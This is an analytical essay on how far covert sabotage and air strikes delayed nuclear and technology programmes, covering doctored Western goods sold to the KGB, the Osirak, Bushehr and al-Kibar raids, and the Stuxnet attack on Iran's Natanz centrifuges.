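Weiss expected some of the doctored goods to break down in use. He also thought that if the KGB discovered the scheme, it would start to reject everything it had collected, including genuine items, so the operation "would succeed even if compromised".

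Suppose the CIA slipped 100 faulty machines (an invented number) into the 8,000 that Soviet collectors obtained in one year. The direct damage would be limited to those 100 and whatever depended on them. But if the Soviets learned that about one machine in 80 was faulty, without knowing which, they would have to test all 8,000 or stop using them. Distrust could therefore do far more harm than the faults. The same reasoning applies to the faulty parts that later reached Iran's nuclear programme and to present-day suspicion of foreign AI chips.

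Nobody has published figures for either effect in the Soviet case. Historians would need Soviet maintenance records to measure the direct damage, and even those might not be enough, because so much Soviet equipment broke down anyway. Design mistakes left some ES-1050 computers barely working for long periods after installation, and a few bad chips would have been hard to notice among such failures. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the service had checked its secret purchases thoroughly. If so, it caught some of the doctored goods, or was already carrying out the inspections that Weiss hoped to force on it.

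Weiss writes that the Soviet side never detected the programme. If so, discovering it could not have caused distrust, but his account includes other grounds for KGB suspicion. Vetrov stabbed a fellow officer to death early in 1982, the investigation exposed his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983. From then on the KGB could assume that the West had its shopping list.

There is little sign that Soviet demand for Western technology fell. In 1985, three years after the operation began, the Pentagon reported that Soviet requests were growing by about 15% a year and that the number fully met in 1981–85 would exceed 5,000, up from 3,500 in the previous five years. But many of its detailed figures stop in the early 1980s, too soon to show much of an effect. The Pentagon was also feeding false information to the KGB, so it was unlikely to publish evidence that the KGB had noticed.

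## Did bombing reactors stop Iraq, Iran and Syria?

Air forces bombed reactor sites at Osirak in Iraq, Bushehr in Iran and al-Kibar in Syria between 1980 and 2007. All three reactors were unfinished, so none had made any plutonium. Bomb damage is easier to see than the effect of a doctored computer chip. There is little dispute about what the strikes hit, but people disagree about what the three governments would have done with the reactors and how they reacted to the attacks.

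### The reactor France sold

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. According to Reiter, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor and a much smaller one. The larger reactor, which the French called Osirak and the Iraqis called Tammuz 1, was to be built at Tuwaitha, a research centre outside Baghdad, with its core at the bottom of a pool of ordinary water. Each load of fuel was about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons-grade.

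Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". But Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbade it to build one, and it accepted strict conditions on the reactor. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, lists them in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*: IAEA inspectors would visit regularly, French staff would manage the reactor until 1989, cameras would watch the core, and France would withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

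### Sabotage and two air raids

Israel failed to persuade France to cancel the sale. In early April 1979, the reactor core was awaiting shipment at a plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, when saboteurs got in and set off explosives. France suspected Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and historians generally agree. Time's *Attack* reported that the damage delayed delivery by two years. But Fields (2025), in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, writes that the reactor had already reached Iraq by July 1980, when the first fuel arrived. If he is right, the delay was at most 15 months. Ramberg thinks that destroying the core completely would have set Iraq back years.

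Yahia El-Meshad, the Egyptian-born head of Iraq's nuclear programme, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel in June 1980. Two Iraqi engineers on the project were also murdered, and bombs went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, but the work continued. At about the same time, Saddam himself imprisoned two of the programme's best scientists, first Hussain al-Shahristani, for alleged links to a banned party, and then Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had complained about the arrest.

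Iran made the first air raid on Tuwaitha, on 30 September 1980, a few days into the Iran–Iraq War. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera* describes two Phantom jets that broke off from an attack on a nearby power station. A CIA report that Fields quotes found that they hit "only secondary buildings" at the nuclear site.

The raid disrupted inspections more than it damaged the reactor. Iraq kept the IAEA out for several months, saying the site was unsafe. On 11 October the State Department cabled its embassy in Paris to ask whether French officials were still at Tuwaitha and could get to the fuel, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Some French technicians had stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

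Israel's cabinet debated attacking Iraq's Osiraq reactor on 14 October 1980. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence both doubted that Iraq could build a bomb and feared the political consequences of an attack. Prime Minister Menachem Begin overruled them. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, points out that Begin was also defence minister by then, so the cabinet heard less dissent. Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started up, so that bombing it would not spread radioactive material.

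On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s carrying 16 bombs destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than 90 seconds. Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor June 7 1981* records that the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, although Israel at first put the deaths at no more than three. Israel lost no aircraft or pilots. The UN Security Council condemned the raid.

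The CIA examined the damage two years later in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The bombs had destroyed the reactor's above-ground containment vessel and the control room next to it, also above ground, but had done little or no damage to many components below ground. The CIA thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. The strike would have delayed an Iraqi bomb by about that long if Osirak had been Iraq's only route to one and France had started rebuilding at once.

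France never rebuilt Osirak. Saudi Arabia offered to help pay, but the French government would now supply only Caramel, a newer fuel enriched to about 7%, too low for a weapon. *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (Shafaq News, 2021), which reprints the National Security Archive's introduction to declassified American documents, adds that the war with Iran kept European engineers away and left Iraq short of money. How long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on whether Osirak would have provided one and on what other ways Iraq had to get one.

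### Could Osirak have supplied a bomb?

People who defend the raid need to show that the reactor could have made enough plutonium, that Iraq could have removed it without France or the IAEA stopping it, and that Iraq had no other route as fast.

Estimates of the reactor's plutonium output ranged from 1 to 8 kg a year, and the CIA's report explains much of the spread. If Iraqi engineers put ordinary uranium only into the empty positions in the core, the reactor would make about 1 kg a year. If they also surrounded the core with a blanket of uranium, it might make as much as 10 kg a year, so Iraq would have needed the blanket to build a bomb quickly. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, assumed 25 kg a year, far more than anybody else. At the other extreme, the US Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to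 make enough plutonium for one weapon, even without inspections.

The CIA "strongly" believed that Iraq would find it very difficult to build such a blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kg each, in and out of the pool. The CIA estimated that the reactor would also have used six core loads of fuel instead of the normal three or four. France supplied the fuel and could not have missed the extra orders.

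Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that inspections would have failed. Inspectors would come at most once every two weeks, so Iraq could work between visits. It could also shut them out altogether, as it had in 1980, or black out the site on the pretext of air-raid precautions, which would make the cameras useless. Reiter replies that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreign technicians, who were at the site all the time and filed daily reports.

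Reiter makes the stronger case on whether anybody would have noticed, but his assumption that France would then have cut off the fuel is weaker. The CIA thought in 1983 that neither France nor Italy, Iraq's other main nuclear supplier, wanted to damage relations with a country that sold them oil and bought their weapons. But France had already put some limits on its business with Iraq. It had refused to sell the gas-graphite reactor, and it had secretly told the United States about technical measures that would make the fuel harder to misuse, such as irradiating the uranium before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle.

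Iraq could also have tried to build a bomb directly from the 93% enriched fuel. The CIA wrote that the raid had closed off this option, along with plutonium, until somebody rebuilt the reactor. It was wrong about the fuel France had already delivered, which the raid left intact and Iraq still had nearly ten years later.

There is also some doubt that Iraq meant to make its plutonium at Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer writes in her brief for the Belfer Center that Iraq wanted the reactor to give its engineers experience they could use later if Iraq acquired a larger reactor without inspectors. Lewis (2005) found in *Osirak Revisited* that the Iraqi scientists who had written memoirs or given interviews all said Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme. They had an interest in saying so, but the reactor Iraq bought was badly suited to making plutonium, which also fits a project to train engineers.

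Saddam certainly wanted a bomb before the raid. Captured records show him telling aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. It is less clear whether he had ordered anyone to build one. Reiter reports an order of December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar". David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once co-written an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated.

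### Iraq's secret programme

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on new Iraqi sources. Before the raid, she writes, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb was "both directionless and disorganized". She concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route.

The new programme began in September 1981, three months after the raid. According to a 2010 article quoted in the New Statesman, it had its own organisation and staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam. In the same month, Saddam brought Jafar back from prison to work on it, and later put him in charge. Reiter reports that Saddam told Jafar that Iraq would need something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the NPT, arguing that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them". IAEA inspectors could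 then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the real work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it, more than 17 times the staff and 25 times the money. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller increase, about tenfold for both. Reiter does not date his figures, and the $10 billion may well cover the whole decade. Some of the growth might also have happened without the raid, since Iraq was fighting a long war against a larger neighbour. Even so, the timing of the new organisation and of Jafar's release points to the raid.

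Much of the money achieved little. Fields describes fitful progress until 1987, with scientific and organisational problems. The programme chose to enrich uranium and tried several methods at once, including electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to sort atoms by weight, and centrifuges, for which Iraq obtained technology from West Germany. In 1985 Iraq also began planning a secret plutonium reactor that would reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the wreck of Osirak. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq largely abandoned it in 1988. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and a plan for 1,000.

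The outside world knew very little of this. In June 1983, nearly two years after the programme had started, the CIA wrote that it could see "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Before the raid, French technicians had worked at the centre of Iraq's nuclear effort and reported on it every day. Afterwards, no foreign government had a comparable source.

Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb if it had not invaded Kuwait are fairly close together. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, judges that the invasion was what stopped Iraq from getting one.

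| Who made the estimate | What Iraq would have had |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | No material for a bomb before the 1990s without much more foreign help |
| Jafar, 1990 | Enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994 |
| David Albright, former inspector | Enough for two bombs by 1995 |
| Braut-Hegghammer, 2016 | Weapons in the mid-1990s |
| Fields, 2025 | A weapons capability in the mid-to-late 1990s |

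These dates alone do not show how long the raid delayed Iraq. Ford writes that it gave Israel "at least five to ten years of reprieve", but that is how long Israel was free of an Iraqi nuclear threat, and it might have been free of one for that long without the raid. Some estimates made in 1981 put Iraq five to ten years away from a weapon, or between 1986 and 1991. If they were right, the raid delayed Iraq by between a few years and a decade. But they could be right only if Iraq had a source of material for a weapon, and Osirak was a poor one.

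A larger reactor would have been a better source of plutonium. Shortly before the raid, Iraq was discussing a 300-megawatt power reactor with an Italian company. The CIA estimated that this reactor could give Iraq significant quantities of plutonium in nine or ten years, and did not expect Iraq to complete any power reactor before the early 1990s. The Italian design existed only as a prototype, inspectors would have monitored the reactor too, and by Reiter's account Iraqi scientists had still not solved the problems of weapon design by 1991. A bomb made this way is unlikely to have been ready much before the dates in the table. On this comparison, the raid delayed Iraq by a few years at most, and perhaps not at all.

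Tamsett argues that the raid also made suppliers more careful. Reiter finds this puzzling, because the raid revealed nothing new about Iraq's intentions and Iraq went on to buy a great deal of sensitive equipment. The CIA's report gives Tamsett some support. According to the report, Saddam responded to the raid by appealing for international help to get the Arabs nuclear weapons, which made Iraq's Western partners more aware of the risk. Talks about one power reactor appeared to have stalled by 1983. The raid may therefore have helped to close the plutonium route by provoking Saddam's appeal, although German firms kept the enrichment route open.

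Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, makes a more modest case. He accepts that the raid only delayed Iraq, but argues that the delay was just long enough to leave Saddam without a bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. This is true only if Iraq would have had a bomb by then without the raid, and very little in the record suggests that, given the state of Iraq's weapon design.

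Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the evidence best. The raid's defenders are right that Iraq lost a reactor, a place to train its engineers and probably an easier route to a bomb, although Osirak was unlikely to provide the material for one, as Reiter argues. His suggestion that the raid sped up Iraq's programme is plausible but harder to prove, because it depends on the programme otherwise continuing without clear direction. Saddam had other reasons to organise it better, and the most detailed testimony about his motives comes from scientists who worked for him.

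### What the bombing missed in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991. In the months between, Iraqi officials tried to get a bomb sooner by using fuel that inspectors had been checking for years. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists almost 14 kg of Russian uranium enriched to 50%, 11.9 kg of French uranium enriched to 93%, and nearly half a kilogram more at 93%. The officials planned to wait until after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990, then take all of it and enrich it further.

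Together these stocks contained about 18 kg of uranium-235. Albright's estimates of Iraq's later production imply about 18 kg of enriched uranium per bomb, so Iraq had roughly enough for one, and less after processing losses. According to Ramberg, the attempt failed, but it shows the weakness of inspections that count material at known intervals, since a government ready to break the rules can begin the day after a visit.

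The coalition had about 1,760 combat aircraft and almost complete control of the air, and its strikes extensively damaged Tuwaitha. But a study by independent scholars for the Pentagon found that bombing had not destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, despite what wartime briefings had suggested, according to a summary in the Los Angeles Times, *Air Power--No Magic Bullet*. UN inspectors found only slight damage at many of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites. The planners had apparently not known that some of these sites existed.

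The centrifuge programme was among the parts that the bombing missed. *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*, a CIA paper published on Health.mil, names two sites near Baghdad that the coalition did not bomb. Iraqi engineers were developing centrifuges at one of them, the Rashidiyah laboratory. The work was going to expand to the other, Al Furat, which was still an empty shell but could have made the machines and housed at least a small plant.

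Inspectors completed the destruction of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The ceasefire terms let the IAEA search anywhere and destroy what it found. Its teams uncovered the enrichment programme, destroyed the equipment and demolished the main buildings at Al Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on weapon design. By early 1994 they had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium. Inspectors do not need to know a target's location in advance, as bombers do, because they can question staff, read purchase records and come back.

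The inspections depended partly on bombing, though. Iraq accepted them because a bombing and ground campaign had defeated it and it was under heavy sanctions. Even then, it concealed what it could for years.

Iraq's record after 1991 is the best available evidence on what made the difference. Iraq built a large secret programme within a decade of the 1981 raid. It built nothing comparable in the 12 years after 1991, as American investigators established after the occupation in 2003, even though its scientists knew much more about nuclear weapons in 1991 than in 1981. According to exportcontrols.info, Iraq still had considerable know-how after the war and the inspections. Iraq was much poorer in the 1990s, which explains part of the contrast. Most of the rest is probably due to the inspections and sanctions, since Iraq was bombed in both cases.

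### Iraq's attacks on Bushehr

In March 1984 Iraq began bombing two large, unfinished power reactors near Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast. It had condemned Israel for a similar attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor under international safeguards. The West German company Kraftwerk Union had begun building the Bushehr reactors for the Shah in 1975 but stopped in 1979, after the Iranian revolution and a dispute over payment. By then one reactor was mostly built and the other about half built.

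Iraqi aircraft attacked the site several times between 1984 and July 1988 and badly damaged both reactor buildings. Iran had been trying to get the Germans to finish the plant, but Kraftwerk Union had said it would not resume construction during the war. The raid that had the greatest effect, in November 1987, killed about ten people, including a West German engineer, and the remaining Germans then left.

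Germany did not return when the war ended, partly because the United States opposed the project. In 1995 Iran signed a contract with Russia, whose engineers had to fit Russian equipment into a building designed for a German reactor. Bushehr first supplied electricity in September 2011, more than 27 years after the first raid.

The raids caused only part of that delay. Work had already stopped five years before they began. After the raids, American pressure on suppliers, the difficulty of combining two designs, and Russia's slow progress delayed the plant further. The raids did wreck nearly finished structures and remove the one contractor that knew the plant. Nobody can say how many of the 27 years this accounts for, because even without the raids Kraftwerk Union might never have returned to a country at war with its neighbour and on bad terms with the West.

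Delaying Bushehr did little to delay an Iranian bomb. The German reactors there were pressurised-water reactors. When the CIA considered in 1983 whether Iraq might buy one, it concluded that secretly diverting plutonium from such a reactor was "almost impossible", although the reactor would produce it in large quantities. Iran later pursued weapons material through enrichment, and it began secretly acquiring centrifuge technology during the war with Iraq. There is no good evidence that the raids on Bushehr caused this. Iraq was also firing missiles at Iranian cities and using chemical weapons against Iranian troops, and either gave Iran a stronger reason to want a deterrent than the loss of a power station.

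### Why did Syria not rebuild?

On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials published photographs, taken inside the building before the raid, that showed a nearly complete gas-graphite reactor of North Korean design. Syria denied that it was a reactor, and had by then cleared the ruins and built over the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

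Reiter's main objections to the Osirak raid do not apply to al-Kibar. It was the type of reactor that France had refused to sell Iraq because it was so good at making plutonium. It used natural uranium, so no foreign government could stop it by withholding enriched fuel. It was also secret, so no inspectors could notice a diversion. The main gap in the case against Syria is that American intelligence had not found a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel.

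Syria is not known to have replaced al-Kibar, which makes the raid the most successful of the attacks on reactors. One explanation is that Syria could not build a reactor by itself. Ramberg, who is generally sceptical about bombing, treats al-Kibar as an exception in his article for the Arms Control Association, and suggests that an attack can end a programme if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer thought in 2016 that President Assad would probably fail if he tried to revive the programme, because a personal dictatorship in a weak state lacks the institutions to manage a nuclear programme, even with a lot of foreign help.

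Iraq could switch to another technology after it lost its reactor, but Syria apparently had no alternative. Both countries had relied on a single foreign-supplied plant, so that alone does not explain the difference. Iraq had hundreds of scientists, oil money and a choice of Western firms willing to sell to it. Syria had far fewer specialists, less money and one supplier, North Korea, which could not easily have built a second reactor there unnoticed once the photographs were public.

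Another explanation is that Israel's silence made it easier for Assad to do nothing. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, so Assad, who denied having a reactor, did not have to explain to his public why he was not avenging it. After Osirak, by contrast, Begin defended the attack to the world's press, and Saddam publicly called for an Arab bomb. Silence may well have helped prevent a war in autumn 2007. It is a weaker explanation for what came later, because the American disclosure of April 2008 ended the secrecy after seven months, and Syria still neither retaliated nor, so far as is known, rebuilt. Iraq did not strike back at Israel in 1981 either, despite the publicity, because it was busy fighting Iran.

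Assad's denial probably did more to hinder rebuilding than Israel's silence did. Iraq could announce that it would rebuild Osirak, ask France to do the work and accept Saudi money for it. Syria insisted it had never had a reactor, so it could not openly ask anyone to replace it, and it would have had to hide any new site from the IAEA, which was now asking questions.

The civil war, which is sometimes also given as the reason, cannot explain why Syria did not begin to rebuild in 2007 or 2008, because it started in March 2011, three and a half years after the raid. Iraq, by comparison, set up its secret programme three months after the Osirak strike. The war does explain why a later attempt would have been nearly impossible. The government lost control of much of the country, and from 2014 Islamic State held the area around al-Kibar. Israeli officials have since argued that without the raid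 the group might have gained control of a reactor.

Syria may have tried something in those first years that nobody detected. Two years after Osirak, the CIA saw no weapons programme in Iraq when there was one, so a lack of evidence from 2008 or 2009 is, on its own, only weak evidence that Syria tried nothing. But rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has let the IAEA visit sites that he had kept closed. As far as is publicly known, no one has found a second reactor or an enrichment plant.

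## What did the computer attacks on Iran's nuclear work achieve?

A Dutch mole installed sabotage software on computers in Iran in the autumn of 2007, at about the time Israel bombed Syria's reactor, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zetter Zero Day. The software, later known as Stuxnet, made centrifuges fail at Natanz, Iran's largest uranium enrichment plant, while the operators saw normal readings. A Belarusian antivirus firm found it in 2010. American officials have told reporters that the attack was a joint operation with Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

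Syria could not replace its reactor, but Iran built thousands of centrifuges and expected some to break, so breaking a few more could not permanently stop the enrichment plant at Natanz. Estimates of how much Stuxnet delayed the plant range from hardly at all to several years.

### An attack that looked like bad luck

Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on a European design of about 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. According to *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by Langner, one of the control-systems specialists who first worked out what Stuxnet did, Iran never got the machine to run reliably, and operators at Natanz were used to seeing centrifuges fail. Iran probably lowered the pressure to spare the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside, and each centrifuge did at best half the work it could have done. Iran made up for this by building new centrifuges faster than the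 old ones broke. It also added a protection system that isolated a failing machine so that the rest could keep running.

Stuxnet had two main versions, each with a different payload, the part of a malicious program that does the damage. The earlier payload, in circulation by 2007, interfered with the protection system and raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded normal readings beforehand and played them back to the control room during the attack. It also monitored the centrifuges so that it could stop before large numbers of them failed, and Langner infers that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early. The design was so intricate that a small change in the plant's layout could make it useless, and Iran changed the layout over time.

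In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler payload that changed the speed of the rotors about once a month and was much easier to notice. Langner found that only the pressure attack replayed recorded readings, though popular accounts usually claim that the speed attack did too. During the speed attack, any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value, but staff in the hall could have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

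The 2009 version could also copy itself from one computer to another, whereas somebody had to carry the earlier one to its target. Langner suggests that the attackers may have lost access to the computers of people who worked at the plant. He also thinks they had come to care less about delaying Iran than about finding out what such a weapon could do. He is speculating from the code, but this would explain why they became so much less careful to avoid discovery.

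The attackers could have used the pressure attack to destroy hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. By choosing secrecy, the attackers limited the damage they could do, because the operators would blame bad luck only while failures stayed fairly close to the usual rate.

### About 1,000 centrifuges

The best evidence of what happened comes from the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many it was feeding with uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group run by the former weapons inspector David Albright, used those reports to look for signs of an attack. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded that Iran had removed and replaced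 about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, about 12% of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, gives a similar number, 980, but says this was one-fifth of the plant's centrifuges. The two shares are compatible if Cato counted only the centrifuges that were enriching uranium, since thousands of others were spinning empty or not running.

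Some of the 1,000 centrifuges would have broken anyway. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10% of the IR-1s might fail in a year. At that rate, Iran would have lost about 220 in three months, leaving nearly 800 that ordinary breakage does not explain.

Most of the trouble was in one section of the plant, which held 18 cascades (groups of 164 centrifuges linked by pipes). In June 2009, 12 of these cascades were enriching uranium, but by November only six were. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of them, or 1,804 centrifuges, about 800 more than it replaced. Many of the centrifuges that stopped had therefore probably not broken. *After Stuxnet* (Van Dine, 2017) reports that Iran shut down cascades for months, which limited the damage because Stuxnet could not harm a centrifuge that was not spinning. Six cascades in that section were still out of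 use in August 2010.

Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the failures but did not claim to have proved it. The normal running speed written into Stuxnet's code almost exactly matches the IR-1's. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, also admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number of our centrifuges". But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the type of equipment that would trigger the speed attack. They also considered whether a batch of centrifuges had been badly made, though this would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. American officials later gave reporters accounts of the operation that make Stuxnet the most likely cause, but the number of failures it caused is still an estimate.

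Production rose despite the failures. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium, the grade that power stations use, went from 80 kg a month to 120 kg between 2009 and 2010, according to the Cato Institute. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

Cato suggests that the attacks spurred Iran to produce more. The figures can't establish this, because the plant was new and still growing, so output was likely to rise anyway. Albright and colleagues point out that output stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. During 2010 Iran also had to feed in more uranium to get the same amount of product, although nobody outside Iran knows whether Stuxnet was the reason.

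### Why the estimates differ

Early reports claimed that Stuxnet had set Iran back by three to five years. Officials in the Obama administration later put the delay at 18 to 24 months, according to David Sanger of The New York Times, who described the operation in 2012. Ivanka Barzashka and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, are much more sceptical.

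| Who made the estimate | Effect |
|---|---|
| American officials | Delay of 18 to 24 months |
| Langner | Delay of two years |
| Albright and colleagues | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, and perhaps a temporary setback |
| Lindsay | At best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself" |
| Barzashka | Evidence "circumstantial and inconclusive"; Iran may even have benefited |

They disagree partly because Lindsay's phrase describes how fast the plant enriched uranium, while the officials were talking about the whole programme. But most of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what Iran would have done without the attack, and rough arithmetic shows how much those assumptions matter.

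By Langner's figures, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. Output was about 120 kg a month, or about 30 kg for every 1,000 working centrifuges. If Iran had wanted to run 5,000 but was 1,000 short for the nine months from November 2009 to August 2010, it would have lost 270 kg. That would have been a fifth of its planned output for the period, equivalent to a delay of 1.8 months, and is less than 4% of what Iran added to its stockpile between 2008 and 2013.

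Now suppose Iran had meant to run all 9,000 centrifuges. It would have made 270 kg a month instead of 120, so it lost 150 kg for each month the expansion was stalled. After two years the shortfall would be 3,600 kg, or about 13 months of the larger plant's output. For an 18-month delay, the stall would have had to last about 32 months. The officials' estimate is therefore possible, but only if Stuxnet kept thousands of undamaged centrifuges idle for years.

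The attack may have kept some of Iran's centrifuges idle. Van Dine writes that the breakages forced Iran to use up its spare centrifuges sooner and to spend time and resources on an investigation, which delayed its plans to expand the plant. Engineers would have had good reason to wait before adding machines to a plant where they kept failing and nobody knew why.

But Iran had been slow long before Stuxnet. Langner observes that Pakistan went from nothing to enriching uranium in two years, while Iran took more than ten despite having more money and Khan's help. He also thinks Iran was in no rush to build up a stockpile. If so, even without sabotage it might have left many of the 5,000 centrifuges in stock, and an estimate that attributes all the missing expansion to Stuxnet is too high.

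His own estimate of a two-year delay has a similar problem. He reckons that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by two years at most. But Iran had more centrifuges in stock than it was running, so it could have refilled the plant and would mainly have needed time to install them. Losing a quarter as many seems unlikely to have caused a two-year delay, unless Iran spent most of that time searching for the cause.

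On the best reading of the record, the attacks lost Iran about two months' output of enriched uranium and slowed its expansion by an amount nobody can measure. Even that may not have delayed a bomb. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its work on weapons in 2003. If that was right, Iran had no active weapons work for the loss of uranium to delay. Israeli and German agencies, however, believed that the work had resumed in 2005.

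### Did it help the negotiations?

According to Zetter's Zero Day, the attackers wanted to slow enrichment to buy time and bring Iran back to negotiations. Iran did agree to freeze parts of its programme in November 2013, more than three years after the discovery of Stuxnet. By then it had almost ten times as much enriched uranium as in 2008, which strengthened its bargaining position. The Cato Institute compares the later nuclear deal, which let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges, with Iran's 2003 offer to accept intrusive inspections if the United States ended its hostile policy. Iran had 164 centrifuges when it made that offer.

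In 2010, while the attack was under way, Iran agreed with Turkey and Brazil to send low-enriched uranium abroad. There is no sign that broken centrifuges persuaded it, and it could hardly have been giving in to an attack it had not yet identified. Secret sabotage is a poor way to apply pressure, because the target has to know who is attacking and what they want before it can give in. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, reported that the government deliberately expanded its programme to show that pressure would not work without concessions. This suggests that Stuxnet failed to soften Iran's position, though it does not show that the attack hardened it, because Iran was also responding to sanctions and threats.

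### What it cost the attackers and Iran

Nobody outside the two governments knows what Stuxnet cost to build, because neither has published a budget. Most outside estimates start from the code and guess how many people wrote it and how long they took, which leaves out much of the expense. According to Van Dine, the largest investments probably went into making the damage look like ordinary mechanical failure, and learning about the plant was probably expensive too.

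The 2009 version also exploited several flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about. Such flaws could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so a handful would have been worth a million dollars or more. The attackers had run a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 and shown the results to President Bush, who then authorised the operation. They also needed details of the equipment at Natanz that even the IAEA did not have, as Albright and colleagues learned from officials close to the agency.

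Stuxnet's costs to Iran were replacement centrifuges, lost output, the investigation and better security. In a 2017 article, Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of security and technology, concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also judged that cost probably had little influence on either side's decisions, because both valued the outcome far more than the money.

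Langner, on the other hand, calls digital weapons "dirt cheap". He was comparing them with conventional weapons, so he and Slayton could both be right. A digital attack can cost far less than an air campaign and still cost more than the centrifuges it breaks. It also puts no pilots at risk, and nobody is known to have died because of Stuxnet.

Lindsay argues from the Stuxnet case that turning software into a weapon is so complicated that computer attacks mainly add a little to the power of states that are already strong. Many American officials had warned that such attacks would let weak states hurt strong ones. Lindsay also thinks the complexity of such attacks makes defence more feasible than people generally assume.

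This is persuasive for an attack like Stuxnet, which had to damage one particular plant for years without anyone noticing. Iran was also unusually resilient, with thousands of spare centrifuges and a protection system built to cope with breakdowns. Van Dine points out that attackers who do not mind being discovered could skip most of the disguise, which was probably the most expensive part. Slayton's result therefore does not establish a general ratio between the costs of attack and defence.

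### Discovery and its consequences

The 2009 version spread well beyond Natanz, as contractors' laptops carried it to other clients' networks. It eventually infected more than 100,000 computers around the world, according to two West Point scholars quoted by the Cato Institute. Van Dine writes that it didn't damage those machines because it was written to act only on specific equipment. Zetter Zero Day reports that it made some of them crash, which led to its discovery. On either account, it did little harm to bystanders for a program that spread so widely.

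Discovery hurt the attackers more. Specialists publicly analysed the code, and Iran could begin to clean its computers and close the gaps that had let the program in. Later attacks on Natanz included explosions. The code also became available for anyone to study. Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that hostile countries might use a modified version against American power grids. Lindsay's argument about complexity gives some reason to doubt that copying it would be easy, since an attack on a new target would need its own intelligence and engineering. But Langner argues that although the attack was specific to Natanz, its tactics would work elsewhere.

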